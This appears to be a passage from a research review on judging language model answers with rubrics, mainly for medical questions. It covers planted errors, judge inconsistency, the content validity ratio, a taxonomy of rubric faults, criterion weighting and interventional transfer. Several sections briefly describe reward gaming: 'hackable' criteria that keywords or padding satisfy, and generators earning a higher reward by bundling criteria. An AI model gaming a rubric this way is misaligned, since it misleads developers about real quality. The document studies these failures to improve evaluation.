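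| Overgeneralisation | Applies a finding about one group to everyone | 0.552 | 0.506 | 64% |
| Dosage error | Changes a dose or schedule | 0.541 | 0.512 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | Presents something uncertain as definite | 0.541 | 0.497 | 79% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a diagnosis without support | 0.524 | 0.497 | 80% |
| Threshold error | Changes a cut-off, such as a blood pressure target | 0.518 | 0.517 | 88% |
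| Evidence fabrication | Cites an invented study, statistic or guideline | 0.516 | 0.501 | 95% |
| Failure to seek information | Removes a request for details or tests | 0.335 (6 pairs) | 0.555 | 33% |

Only the first three types of error lowered the HealthBench score in most pairs. Dosage and threshold errors, which every reviewer thought could change care, lowered it at a rate close to chance. The generated rubrics in *LiveMedBench* often missed much the same errors as the physicians' rubrics did.

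### Missing criterion or careless judge?

A tie alone doesn't prove that a criterion is missing, since the judge might have overlooked the error. The last column of the table helps distinguish these two explanations. Overall, about two-thirds of the planted errors had no relevant question-specific criterion, so even a perfect judge would have had little basis for penalizing them.

This probably understates the problem, because the definition of "relevant" was broad. A criterion counted as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug, so "mentions paracetamol" would count even though it can't detect a wrong dose. That may partly explain why relevant criteria didn't do very well either. Individually, they had a paired AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.508 for irrelevant ones.

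Changing the judge can also help distinguish the explanations. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, the paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ties were the most common outcome for all three. For threshold errors, the AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 with every judge, which suggests that the problem lies in the rubrics. For additional diagnoses, however, it rose from 0.512 with GPT-4.1 to 0.780 with Gemini, a difference too large to attribute to chance even with only 41 pairs. GPT-4.1 apparently missed errors that Gemini detected with the same rubrics, perhaps because Gemini used its own medical knowledge when applying the broader criteria.

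Judges are also inconsistent. When GPT-4.1 graded the main HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13% of the outcomes changed, which may account for some of the losses.

Longer rubrics give this noise more chances to affect the result. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but when scores differed, they were less likely to favour the original. The original scored higher in 88% of untied pairs for the shortest rubrics and 68% for the longest. The paired AUROC hardly changed (0.573 and 0.597), so extra criteria did little to make up for missing ones.

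### Generated rubrics on MedHallu

Farrow and colleagues tested generated rubrics more directly on MedHallu, a dataset that pairs correct answers to medical research questions with convincing false ones. They compared three kinds of rubric on 490 pairs. The first was a fixed list of 12 general criteria they wrote themselves. The second came from the OpenRubrics generator, which is prompted for "universal principles". The third came from the RubricHub pipeline, which writes criteria about specific facts. The table gives the paired AUROC with a weak judge and a strong one. A pair is "hard" if most of the models that tried to detect the false answer failed.

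| Rubric | Average number of criteria | All pairs, Qwen3-14B | All pairs, GPT-4.1 | Hard pairs, Qwen3-14B | Hard pairs, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 12 | 0.583 | 0.794 | 0.397 | 0.641 |
| OpenRubrics | 8.4 | 0.626 | 0.669 | 0.513 | 0.580 |
| RubricHub | 28.8 | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.736 | 0.792 |

RubricHub did best throughout, and the choice of judge model mattered much less. A weak judge can check a response against a criterion that states the correct fact, but it has to rely on its own knowledge to apply "the response must be medically accurate."

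Farrow and colleagues conclude that more specific rubrics discriminate better, but the OpenRubrics results fit this conclusion less well. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, criteria written for each question did worse than the fixed list, even though the fixed list contains no medical facts. Tailoring a rubric to a question seems to help only if it adds facts that the judge can check.

To test this, the researchers had a model classify the RubricHub criteria for the hard pairs, and it labelled 79% of them as checks on a specific fact. Without these criteria, the paired AUROC with GPT-4.1 fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Removing four-fifths of any rubric would probably produce more ties, so the fall in AUROC may not be due only to the loss of fact checks. However, among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, those that checked a fact were about twice as likely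 as the others to favour the correct answer, which also suggests that the fact checks matter.

RubricHub also had an unusual advantage on MedHallu, which takes its correct answers from the conclusions of research abstracts. The pipeline could read the rest of the abstract while writing the rubric. A small model that only checked each answer against the same text did almost as well as the RubricHub rubrics. A developer generating a rubric for a new patient's question wouldn't normally have a document that reveals so much of the answer, so these figures are probably optimistic.

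### Errors aimed at the rubric

In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on generated rubrics for 254 HealthBench questions. They had GPT-4.1 make one clinically important change to a good reference answer, such as removing a warning or adding unjustified reassurance.

One rubric generator searches medical websites, breaks what it finds into single facts and drafts a rubric. An auditing step then checks the draft against those facts and adds a criterion for any important fact the draft doesn't cover. With the finished rubrics, the original answer won 38.2% of the comparisons and tied the rest. With rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone, it won 30.4% and tied 68.6%.

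Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.977 for their method, but this can't be the paired AUROC defined above. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.382 + 0.618/2, or about 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.65 for GPT-4o's rubrics and 0.58 for a judge with no rubric.

Farrow and colleagues say that the model that added the errors was instructed to contradict the rubric under test. Chen and colleagues mention only the kinds of error when they describe the edits. If the errors were aimed at the rubric, the test shows whether a judge can use the criteria already in it, but can't reveal missing ones. If they were aimed at Chen and colleagues' rubrics in particular, the test would also favour those rubrics over GPT-4o's. The high number of ties would still mean that many errors left the score unchanged even though the rubric covered them.

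The auditing step can find gaps in a rubric. Without it, the share of comparisons that the original won fell by 7.75 percentage points on a HealthBench subset, while the share of physicians' requirements that the rubric covered fell by only 2 points. The audit therefore seems to add criteria that help catch errors, even if few of them match what the physicians wrote. But it can only find gaps in the rubric's coverage of facts that the search retrieved.

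### Flipping, deleting and padding

Cruder damage is easier to produce and doesn't require medical knowledge. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random and added irrelevant ones. They tested HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general requests to chatbots.

Scores fell steeply as more sentences were reversed, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, often lowering the score by a quarter only after more than 35% of the sentences had been changed.

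Reversing the meaning of many sentences is likely to contradict something the rubric checks, so a lower score shows that the rubric and judge respond to meaning, but not that they would detect a single wrong dose. Farrow and colleagues changed a few words at a time, and most of their edits didn't change the score.

The padding result suggests a missing criterion only if the score is meant to measure concision as well as clinical soundness.

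Deletion is more informative when researchers choose what to delete. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which derives rubrics for long research reports from reports by experts, removed every passage that answered a given rubric question. The average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted text barely changed. This is good evidence that the scores depend on the right content. But because the deletions are based on the rubric's questions, the test can't reveal a question that is missing from the rubric.

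Researchers can also damage the rubric instead of the response, as Aich and colleagues did, to test whether measures of rubric quality detect a known defect.

Even blind error injection can find only the kinds of error on the researchers' list, and planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones models make on their own. The result also depends on the original answers. When Farrow and colleagues used OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker model, to write them, the paired AUROC on HealthBench was 0.664, compared with 0.608 for o3's answers with errors from the same model. The difference in length explained some of this gap, since the rubrics caught fewer errors in longer answers.

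### Adding criteria for known errors

One remedy is to add a criterion for each type of error. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 definitions into negative criteria worth −7 points each and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 found the planted error using the criterion written for it.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Evidence fabrication | 90.6% |
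| Over-triage | 86.4% |
| Treatment error | 61.8% |
| Under-triage | 43.6% |
| Dosage error | 30.8% |
| Threshold error | 16.7% |
| Omission | 2.2% |
| Overgeneralisation | 1.4% |

The evidence fabrication criterion mostly detected that an answer cited a study, despite its excellent result. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still labeled 29 of them fabricated, often because it treated the publication date as being in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024. A model trained on this criterion could therefore learn to stop citing evidence.

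The criterion for failing to seek information had a similar problem. The judge applied it to about 45% of the original answers, which contained no planted errors, but applied the other criteria to less than 2% of them.

The low figures for dosage and threshold errors are easier to understand. A criterion such as "recommends the wrong dose" doesn't give the correct dose, so the judge has to know it already.

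### Checking claims against evidence

Another remedy is to fact-check the response. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split each response into claims (about 32 on average), turn each claim into a Google search and decide whether the results supported it. They tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied under the rubric. They left out errors that remove text, because a search can't check a missing claim.

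The method picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and labeled it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors, all of which the rubrics had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original responses. Nobody had verified those responses, so some flags may mark real mistakes by o3. Others may come from poor search results or bad judgment.

Results varied widely by error type, which the overall figures don't show. The method flagged all 35 fabricated studies, but also 54% of the original versions. For threshold errors, it flagged 22 of the 36 edited answers and 19 of the 36 originals, so a flag was weak evidence that the number was wrong. Better sources might help. The researchers considered MedScore, a more thorough method designed for medicine, but it produced about 170 claims per answer and cost more than they could afford.

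### Which omissions can be anticipated?

The errors that rubrics caught most often were usually ones that a reader could anticipate from the question alone, such as missed urgency when the patient has chest pain or an unsafe drug when the patient is pregnant. The physicians' rubrics had a relevant criterion for 76% of the under-triage errors. A generator that sees only the question has the same clues, so developers can reasonably expect it to write criteria on urgency, the main treatment and the dangers created by facts the patient has mentioned. If a planted error of this kind doesn't lower the score, a developer can usually add the missing criterion.

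A generator can predict only some of the doses and thresholds that a response will mention. With access to medical references, it could include the correct ibuprofen dose for the child's weight in a rubric for the ear infection question. But a response might mention four other drugs, each with its own dose and schedule. A rubric that covered every drug a response might mention would be very long, and most of its criteria would be irrelevant to any given response.

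A fabricated study or an unsupported extra diagnosis is even harder to anticipate, because it can appear in an answer to almost any question. The physicians' rubrics had a relevant criterion for only 5% of the fabricated studies. Rubric authors can't list every study a model might fabricate, so a check for these errors has to start from the claims in the response.

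## How can spurious or badly weighted criteria be detected?

Spurious criteria are easier to look for than missing ones because they appear in the rubric and a reviewer can check whether each one belongs. The most direct method is to have a panel of experts vote on each criterion.

### Lawshe's content validity ratio

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a widely used version of this method in 1975. Each panellist labels every item in a test as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio (CVR) compares the number of "essential" votes, $n_e$, with half the size of the panel, $N$:

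$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

If four of five experts call a criterion essential, its CVR is (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. If only two do, it is −0.2. The ratio is 1 when everyone votes "essential", 0 when half the panel does, and −1 when nobody does. The table shows invented votes on five criteria for the walking tour for elderly people.

| Criterion | Essential | Useful | Not necessary | CVR |
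|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules rest breaks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Avoids stairs | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gives opening hours for each attraction | 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Includes a historical fact about each stop | 2 | 0 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Names at least ten stops | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1.0 |

The criteria for opening hours and historical facts have the same CVR, but three panellists thought the historical facts didn't belong at all, while nobody thought the opening hours were unnecessary. The CVR doesn't reflect this difference, so a low value is a reason to review a criterion rather than delete it automatically. Here, the developer could keep the opening hours criterion and give it few points.

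Small panels also produce high ratios by luck. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, calculated how many "essential" votes a criterion needs for there to be at most a 5% chance of getting that many by tossing coins. With five panellists, all five must agree, because five coins give four or more heads about 19% of the time. A panel of eight needs seven votes, a panel of 20 needs 15, and a panel of 40 needs 26. A panel of four can't reach the standard even if it is unanimous. In the table, only the criterion on rest breaks passes. "Avoids stairs" may well be essential too, but a 4–1 vote isn't enough to show it.

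Averaging the ratios over a whole rubric can hide bad criteria. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that some nurse researchers calculated the index for a whole questionnaire by averaging the item scores, while others counted only the items that all the experts agreed on. Suppose a panel of five votes on two rubrics with ten criteria each. In the first, every criterion gets four votes. In the second, eight criteria get all five votes and two get none. Both rubrics have an average CVR of 0.6, but the second contains two criteria that the whole panel rejected.

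### Nine ways a rubric can fail

A low CVR doesn't show what is wrong with a criterion. Aich and colleagues developed a list of possible faults called RIFT, short for Rubric Failure Taxonomy. The fourth version of their paper, from October 2026, lists nine faults. The first version, from April, listed eight and reported different experiments.

To build the list, experts criticised 85 rubrics, some human-written and some generated, over four rounds. GPT-5.2 suggested initial categories based on the experts' complaints, and the experts revised the list until they found no new kinds of fault in new rubrics. Most of the examples below come from the taxonomy, slightly shortened.

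| Fault | Task | Faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Summarise a study | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | Add up 30 invoices | "Totals are correct", with no list of the right totals |
| Non-atomic | Summarise an article | 10 points for being "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" |
| Missing criteria | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Checks only tone, grammar and spelling |
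| Rigid | Write Python code to read a CSV file | Requires one particular library |
| Redundant criteria | Write an essay | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |
| Hackable | Make a recommendation | Requires ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | Write a haiku about winter | Requires five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Write a memo recommending a decision | 5 points for the filename and 1 for the right recommendation |

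Rigid, hackable and misaligned criteria are spurious. Redundancy is a problem with weights, since three criteria about clear writing triple its weight. Subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic criteria may be about the right things, but judges will struggle to apply them consistently.

The categories are sometimes hard to separate. For example, the instructions for annotators use one label, "misaligned or rigid", where the experiments use two.

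### From faults to measurements

Aich and colleagues wanted to detect these faults from the rubric itself, without grading any responses. They used four families of measurements, which they call signals:

- Essentiality is the average CVR of the criteria.
- Domain coverage is how much of the rubric concerns the core of the task, as opposed to general, background or irrelevant matters.
- Relevance to objectives is how closely each criterion relates to what the task is meant to achieve. Aich and colleagues also count the criteria and measure how much they overlap.
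- Weight calibration is how well the points match the panel's views on which criteria are essential.

The first three families contain 17 signals. To test whether these signals respond to faults, the researchers planted some in the 60 expert rubrics described earlier. A model rewrote, merged or duplicated some criteria, and a program deleted others. For example, to make a criterion hackable, the model replaced the real requirement with something easy to fake, such as a keyword or a minimum length.

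For each of the eight faults that don't involve weights, the researchers made a version of every rubric with about half its criteria damaged. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made versions with about a quarter and about three quarters damaged, which brought the total to 720 damaged rubrics. The table shows the main effects for the rubrics with about half their criteria damaged. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and a value above 0.8 usually counts as large.

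| Planted fault | Main change from the original | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable | Average CVR fell | −2.83 |
| Rigid | Average CVR fell | −2.04 |
| Misaligned | Average CVR fell | −1.85 |
| Redundant criteria | The rubric gained 7.3 criteria on average | +2.30 |
| Missing criteria | The rubric lost 7.3 criteria on average | −2.30 |
| Non-atomic | The rubric lost 3.9 criteria on average | −2.47 |
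| Subjective language | Relevance fell slightly | Small |
| Ungrounded verification | Relevance fell slightly | At most 0.32 |

A simple classifier used the pattern of changes to identify the planted fault and was right 75.0% of the time on tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A leading language model that read the rubrics directly was right 56.7% of the time. The language model recognised sound rubrics only 18% of the time, so a developer who relied on it would spend a lot of time repairing sound criteria.

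### Deletion and merging

After the researchers deleted half of a rubric, the remaining criteria were about as essential and relevant as before. The clearest sign of the deletion was that the rubric was shorter.

Merging criteria even made rubrics look better. Suppose a developer combines "schedules rest breaks" and "passes public toilets" into one criterion. A tour that schedules rest breaks but passes no toilets now gets no credit for the breaks. But the combined criterion covers more of the task, so a panel may rate it more relevant than either original. In the experiment, merging raised the average relevance of the criteria, weighted by points, with an effect size of 1.50. Relevance rose further as the researchers merged more criteria.

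A generator trained to write "relevant" criteria could earn a higher reward by bundling requirements, without writing a better rubric. Aich and colleagues recommend always reporting average relevance alongside the number of criteria, which would make this bundling easier to spot.

### Finding a fault without the original rubric

The 75.0% figure is hard to apply to a new rubric. The classifier used the differences between each damaged rubric and its clean original, and every rubric it classified had a fault. A developer with a newly generated rubric has no clean version to compare it with. Three of the eight faults substantially changed the number of criteria, which would help the classifier, but a developer whose rubric has seven criteria can't tell from the count alone that it should have had 14.

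The comparison with the language model was also uneven. The model was given only one rubric at a time and could answer that nothing was wrong, while the classifier had to choose among the eight faults. The 18-point gap therefore doesn't show that the signals would outperform a model given the same information.

Some of the results hold even without the original rubric for comparison. A rubric with half its criteria made hackable had a lower average CVR than a clean rubric for a randomly chosen task about 87% of the time. The figure was about 85% for rigid rubrics and 82% for misaligned ones. So a low average CVR is a useful warning that many criteria are spurious.

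The average CVR is much less useful for finding one bad criterion. The rubrics had about 15 criteria on average, and if the trend in the experiment continues down to a single hackable criterion, the average CVR would fall by only about 0.10. A developer would do better to look at the CVR for each criterion.

The experiment also planted only one kind of fault at a time in expert-written rubrics. Generated rubrics may have several overlapping faults, and these results don't show how common each fault is.

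### When sound criteria have the wrong weights

A rubric's score can be misleading even when every criterion is reasonable. The taxonomy illustrates this with two rubrics for a memo recommending whether to go ahead with a project milestone.

| Criterion | Sensible weights | Poor weights |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the right recommendation | 5 | 1 |
| Reports a key measurement | 3 | 5 |
| Has the correct filename | 1 | 5 |
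| Uses clear headings | Not included | 5 |
| Score if only the recommendation is wrong | 4/9, or 44% | 15/16, or 94% |

With the poor weights, a memo that makes the wrong recommendation can still get 94%.

Aich and colleagues use three measures to detect this problem. The ordering measure is positive if the criteria the panel considers more essential tend to have more points, and negative if they tend to have fewer. The core weight share is the proportion of points for criteria with a CVR above zero. The last measure is the score a response keeps if it fails only the essential criterion worth the fewest points.

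If the panel considers only the recommendation and the measurement essential, the core weight share is 8/9 with the sensible weights and 6/16 with the poor ones. If the panel considers the recommendation the most essential item, the ordering measure is negative for the poor weights.

To test the measures, the researchers moved points from essential criteria to the other criteria in 35 rubrics without changing the wording. At the mildest of three levels, the ordering measure fell from 0.19 to −0.52, and the core weight share fell from 72% to 47%. At the most severe level, the core weight share was 8%. The score after failing an essential criterion, already high at 95.6%, rose to 99.6%.

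These results were close to inevitable, because the researchers used the panel's votes both to decide which criteria should lose points and to measure the effect. The test shows that the measures behave as their formulas imply, but not that the panel was right about which criteria are essential. Of the 17 other signals, only one responded, and it is the only one whose formula includes the weights. Checking only a rubric's wording therefore won't reveal that its points are in the wrong places.

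The measures also don't account for penalties or caps. They would need changes to work on HealthBench rubrics, where many criteria have negative points, and they wouldn't detect the reversed signs in the labour-question rubric.

### How much do the weights change the verdict?

Changing the weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed isolates the effect of the weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Criteria Matter* on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. They use a question about the capital of France to show how equal weights can favor a wrong answer. One response correctly answers Paris, while another answers incorrectly but has a heading and a friendly closing. If each of these three features is a criterion with equal weight, the wrong answer wins by 2/3 to 1/3.

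Yang and colleagues set weights by asking a model which of two criteria is more important, for every possible pair, rather than how many points each criterion deserves. They ask about each pair in both orders and treat the criteria as equal if the answer changes. They then put the answers in a matrix and compute the weights from its principal eigenvector. If the answers form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no weights can satisfy all of them. They measure this kind of inconsistency and, if there is too much, ask the model to compare the criteria again.

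Suppose the more important criterion in a pair counts three times as much as the other. If the model ranks the correct answer above both the heading and the closing, and treats those two as equal, the weights are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. A right answer with neither a heading nor a closing now beats a wrong answer with both, by 0.6 to 0.4. But with four such minor criteria, the correct answer would have a weight of 3/7 and the others a combined 4/7, so a wrong answer that met all four would win again. Comparing importance therefore doesn't remove the need for a cap or a minimum requirement.

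| Test set | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RubricBench* | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Directly assigned weights changed accuracy by less than a point on every test set and lowered it on two. Pairwise comparisons raised accuracy on every test set, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the method's settings separately for each test set.

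Some of the benefit of better weights may come from reducing overlap. A method from Shen and colleagues gives less weight to criteria that tend to receive the same verdicts, without considering their importance. It improved accuracy by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for pairwise comparisons. A developer can therefore look for redundant criteria by checking which ones have correlated verdicts across many responses, as well as by comparing their wording.

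Weights learned from human preferences had a much larger effect in *Support Vector Rubrics*, so a model's estimate of which criteria matter seems to be a poor substitute for human preference data.

### A panel played by one model

Aich and colleagues' measures of essentiality and weight calibration depend on the panel that GPT-5.5 simulated. For each task, a model wrote five short expert profiles from the instructions, without seeing the rubric. For a review of emergency heart cases, the panel had an ambulance medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor.

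The profiles prompt GPT-5.5 to consider different concerns, but its five votes aren't independent, so Ayre and Scally's calculation doesn't apply to them. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion received the same CVR, so we can't tell whether the weights are in the right order.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average CVR dropped about as much as before for hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria, so the result is probably not specific to GPT-5.5. But the models may apply similar standards to criteria, and a Claude model had also introduced the flaws. *RubricBench*'s necessity ratings have a similar weakness because they all come from Haiku.

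### What human reviewers found

In two medical studies from 2026, doctors reviewed model-written criteria. The criteria in *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) concerned decisions about hospital patients, such as whether to adjust a drug dose. The model that wrote them had access to each patient's full record, including what the care team did after the decision. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors then marked each criterion as suitable or unsuitable. They could also edit, add, remove and reorder criteria.

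| | Surgeons | Family doctors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1,136 | 1,360 | 2,496 |
| Judged relevant | 83.1% | 94.0% | 89.1% |
| Modified | 3.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Added | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

If about 11% of the ratings were negative, most of the criteria were at least relevant. This is a much better result than on *RubricBench*, where roughly 71% of generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics, but the two figures measure different things. A criterion can be suitable without being essential, and the generator for the hospital cases had information that wouldn't be available for a new patient.

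The doctors also started from the model's draft, which may explain why they added so little. The family doctors added nothing. Both groups accepted most of the criteria but often changed their order of importance, usually moving accuracy and completeness to the top.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted changes to the physicians' criteria, such as replacing a foreign emergency number with 119. A specialist then chose between the draft and a plain translation, or rewrote the criterion. Two other doctors reviewed the resulting criteria without knowing who or what had written each one, and both approved 93.6% of them.

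This doesn't show that 93.6% of criteria written from scratch would be acceptable, because the model was adapting physicians' criteria and a specialist had already corrected its work. The reviewers flagged 5.0% of the model's drafts that the specialist had accepted, 6.7% of the specialist's rewrites and 14.1% of the plain translations. Most complaints concerned bundled requirements, duplicates, medical accuracy, unclear wording or point values. Hisada and colleagues conclude that the model handled routine substitutions well, but that changes to structure and weights needed a specialist.

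The reviewers rarely agreed about the faults. At least one reviewer flagged each of 65 criteria, but the published agreement rate implies that the reviewers gave the same rating to only about one of these. A high approval rate from one reviewer is therefore limited reassurance, because another doctor might find different problems. Neither study had enough votes per criterion to meet Ayre and Scally's standard, which requires at least five people.

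The Japanese study also shows that unsound criteria can change individual grades while leaving model rankings similar. A criterion that makes sense in one country can become spurious in another. For example, a rubric might penalise a correct statement about a cough syrup's ingredients because the local version has a different formula. When the researchers graded 18 models with both the translated and the adapted rubrics, the rankings were similar (Kendall's correlation was 0.82). But the verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when they simply graded again.

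### Testing a criterion on a good response

Developers can also test a criterion by taking a strong response that fails it and checking whether meeting the criterion would improve the response, as *Rubrics on Trial* does. The criterion that requires two steps in the prime number example would fail this test.

This test seems to provide information that reading the rubric doesn't. When *Rubrics on Trial* left it out, the method's average score on nine evaluation sets fell from 79.2% to 76.1%. When the method compared the text of two rubrics instead of responses that satisfied them, the average fell to 74.3%.

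## Does satisfying the generated criteria make a response better by expert standards?

The test that *Rubrics on Trial* applies to a single criterion also works for a whole rubric. It shows whether satisfying the rubric makes a response better by expert standards, which comparing scores on existing responses can't show.

Suppose a strong, a middling and a weak chatbot each plan the walking tour for elderly people. The strong one includes the rest breaks and step-free routes that the expert rubric rewards, and the opening hours and historical facts that the generated rubric rewards. The weak one includes few of these. Both rubrics rank the three tours in the same order, because a capable model tends to do many things well. But if a developer adds historical facts to the weakest tour, only its score on the generated rubric rises.

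Skalnes and colleagues construct a numerical example in which two rubrics' scores correlate at 1.00 across questions and 0.95 across models, yet editing the responses to pass one rubric raises the average score on the other by only 0.125.

### How interventional transfer works

Their method, interventional transfer, measures how far a deliberate change on one rubric carries over to the other:

1. A model answers a question, and a generator writes a rubric from the question alone.
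2. A judge marks the answer against the generated rubric and the expert rubric.
3. The model that wrote the answer edits it to meet every generated criterion, changing as little as possible. It doesn't see the expert rubric.
4. The judge marks the edited answer against the expert rubric.

The gain is the fall in the number of failed expert criteria, divided by the number that the original answer failed:

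$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{failed before} - \text{failed after}}{\text{failed before}}$$

If the original answer fails four expert criteria and the edited one fails three, the gain is (4 − 3)/4, or 25%. The gain is net, so it is also 25% if the edited answer passes two of the criteria the original failed but fails one the original passed. If an edit causes more failures than it fixes, the gain is negative.

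The researchers can also ask the model to edit the answer so that it fails every generated criterion. The loss is the net number of expert criteria that go from passed to failed, divided by the number passed before the edit. The researchers can run both versions in reverse, using the expert rubric to edit the answer and the generated one to score it. The method treats each rubric as a checklist, rewording negative criteria as positive ones and ignoring point values, so it can't detect bad weights.

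### The HealthBench results

Skalnes and colleagues reused the 105 HealthBench questions from their test of definitions of a match, 15 from each of the benchmark's seven themes. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote and edited the answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics.

| Edit the answer to | Score it on | Practical question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
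| Pass the generated rubric | Expert rubric | Is the generated rubric a good target for training? | 11% gain with Opus 5, no significant gain with the other two |
| Fail the generated rubric | Expert rubric | If the generated score collapses, has the answer really become worse? | 55–70% loss |
| Pass the expert rubric | Generated rubric | Can the generated rubric detect an improvement? | Significant gain only with Qwen3.8-27B |
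| Fail the expert rubric | Generated rubric | Can the generated rubric detect a decline? | 40–65% loss |

The first row matters most for a developer who wants to improve a model. Even with rubrics from Opus 5, meeting every generated criterion fixed only about one in nine of the original answers' failures on the expert criteria. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, there was no net improvement.

The best generator also depends on the task. As a training target, Opus 5 beat Qwen3.8-27B by 11 percentage points (95% interval: 4 to 17). DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about 10 points better than either of the others at detecting a decline. Score correlation showed no significant difference between any two of the three, so a developer who relied on it could easily have picked the wrong one for the task.

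### Why losses carry over more than gains

Part of the difference comes from the size of the edits. GPT-5.6 Terra added or deleted 339 words on average to make answers fail the generated rubric, leaving them at 42% of their original length, but changed only 78 words to make them pass. An answer that has lost more than half its content should score lower on any sensible medical rubric. Cutting answers to the same length without looking at either rubric would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the loss depends on the particular criteria.

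These declines were also drastic, so a generated rubric that detects them could still miss a small but dangerous change, such as the wrong doses that Farrow and colleagues planted.

Size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the difference remained when the researchers had the model edit answers for one criterion at a time. These edits changed the length much less, taking about 29 words to pass a criterion and 63 to fail one. Of the generated criteria that the original answer failed, 82% to 87% moved no expert criterion when the model edited the answer to pass them. Of those it passed, only 47% to 57% moved none when the model edited the answer to fail them.

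A second explanation is that strong answers already meet the requirements that both rubrics share. For the woman in labour, almost any competent answer will advise an emergency transfer, which both the physicians' and the generated criteria cover. Deleting that advice would lower both scores. But a strong answer's remaining gaps are more likely to be specific points that only the physicians' rubric checks, such as uterine massage for heavy bleeding, so meeting every remaining generated criterion wouldn't raise its score on that rubric. The similarity ratings described earlier fit this explanation, because the generated criteria that answers failed were less similar to expert ones than those they passed.

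Overlap between criteria in the same rubric adds to the effect. When the answer already passed an expert criterion, editing it for that criterion also changed the result on another expert criterion in 53% of cases, compared with 29% when the answer had initially failed. One deletion can therefore make an answer fail several criteria, while one addition usually satisfies fewer new ones.

The results also vary with the model that writes the answers. The asymmetry appeared with most of the other response models that Skalnes and colleagues tried, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. Room for improvement can't be the only factor, because these two exceptions didn't have the weakest answers. Sonnet and Grok originally passed 56% and 58% of the expert criteria, while Llama 4 Scout passed only 45%. How a model edits its answers may also matter, since one that adds a bare sentence for each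 criterion would gain less than one that rethinks the answer.

A generated criterion may be sound even if it matches no expert criterion, or if satisfying it doesn't change which expert criteria a response meets. The low gains show that the generated rubrics were poor substitutes for the physicians' rubrics as targets for editing, but the edited answers may still have been better.

### Training as a much larger edit

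Training on a rubric changes the model rather than a single answer. Usually, the model writes several responses to a question, a judge scores each one with the rubric, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. After thousands of questions, researchers test the model on new ones. If it does better on expert rubrics not used in training, it has learned something from the generated criteria that also improves its responses by expert standards.

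Gunjal and colleagues most directly compared generated and expert rubrics as rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions with rewards from different sources, then used the physicians' rubrics to score its answers to 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | Score on physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
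| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics generated without expert input raised the score by 8 points over a plain rating, and did about as well as showing the judge a reference answer. Writing the rubric from the reference added another 4 points. Training the model directly to imitate expert answers gave only 20.4%.

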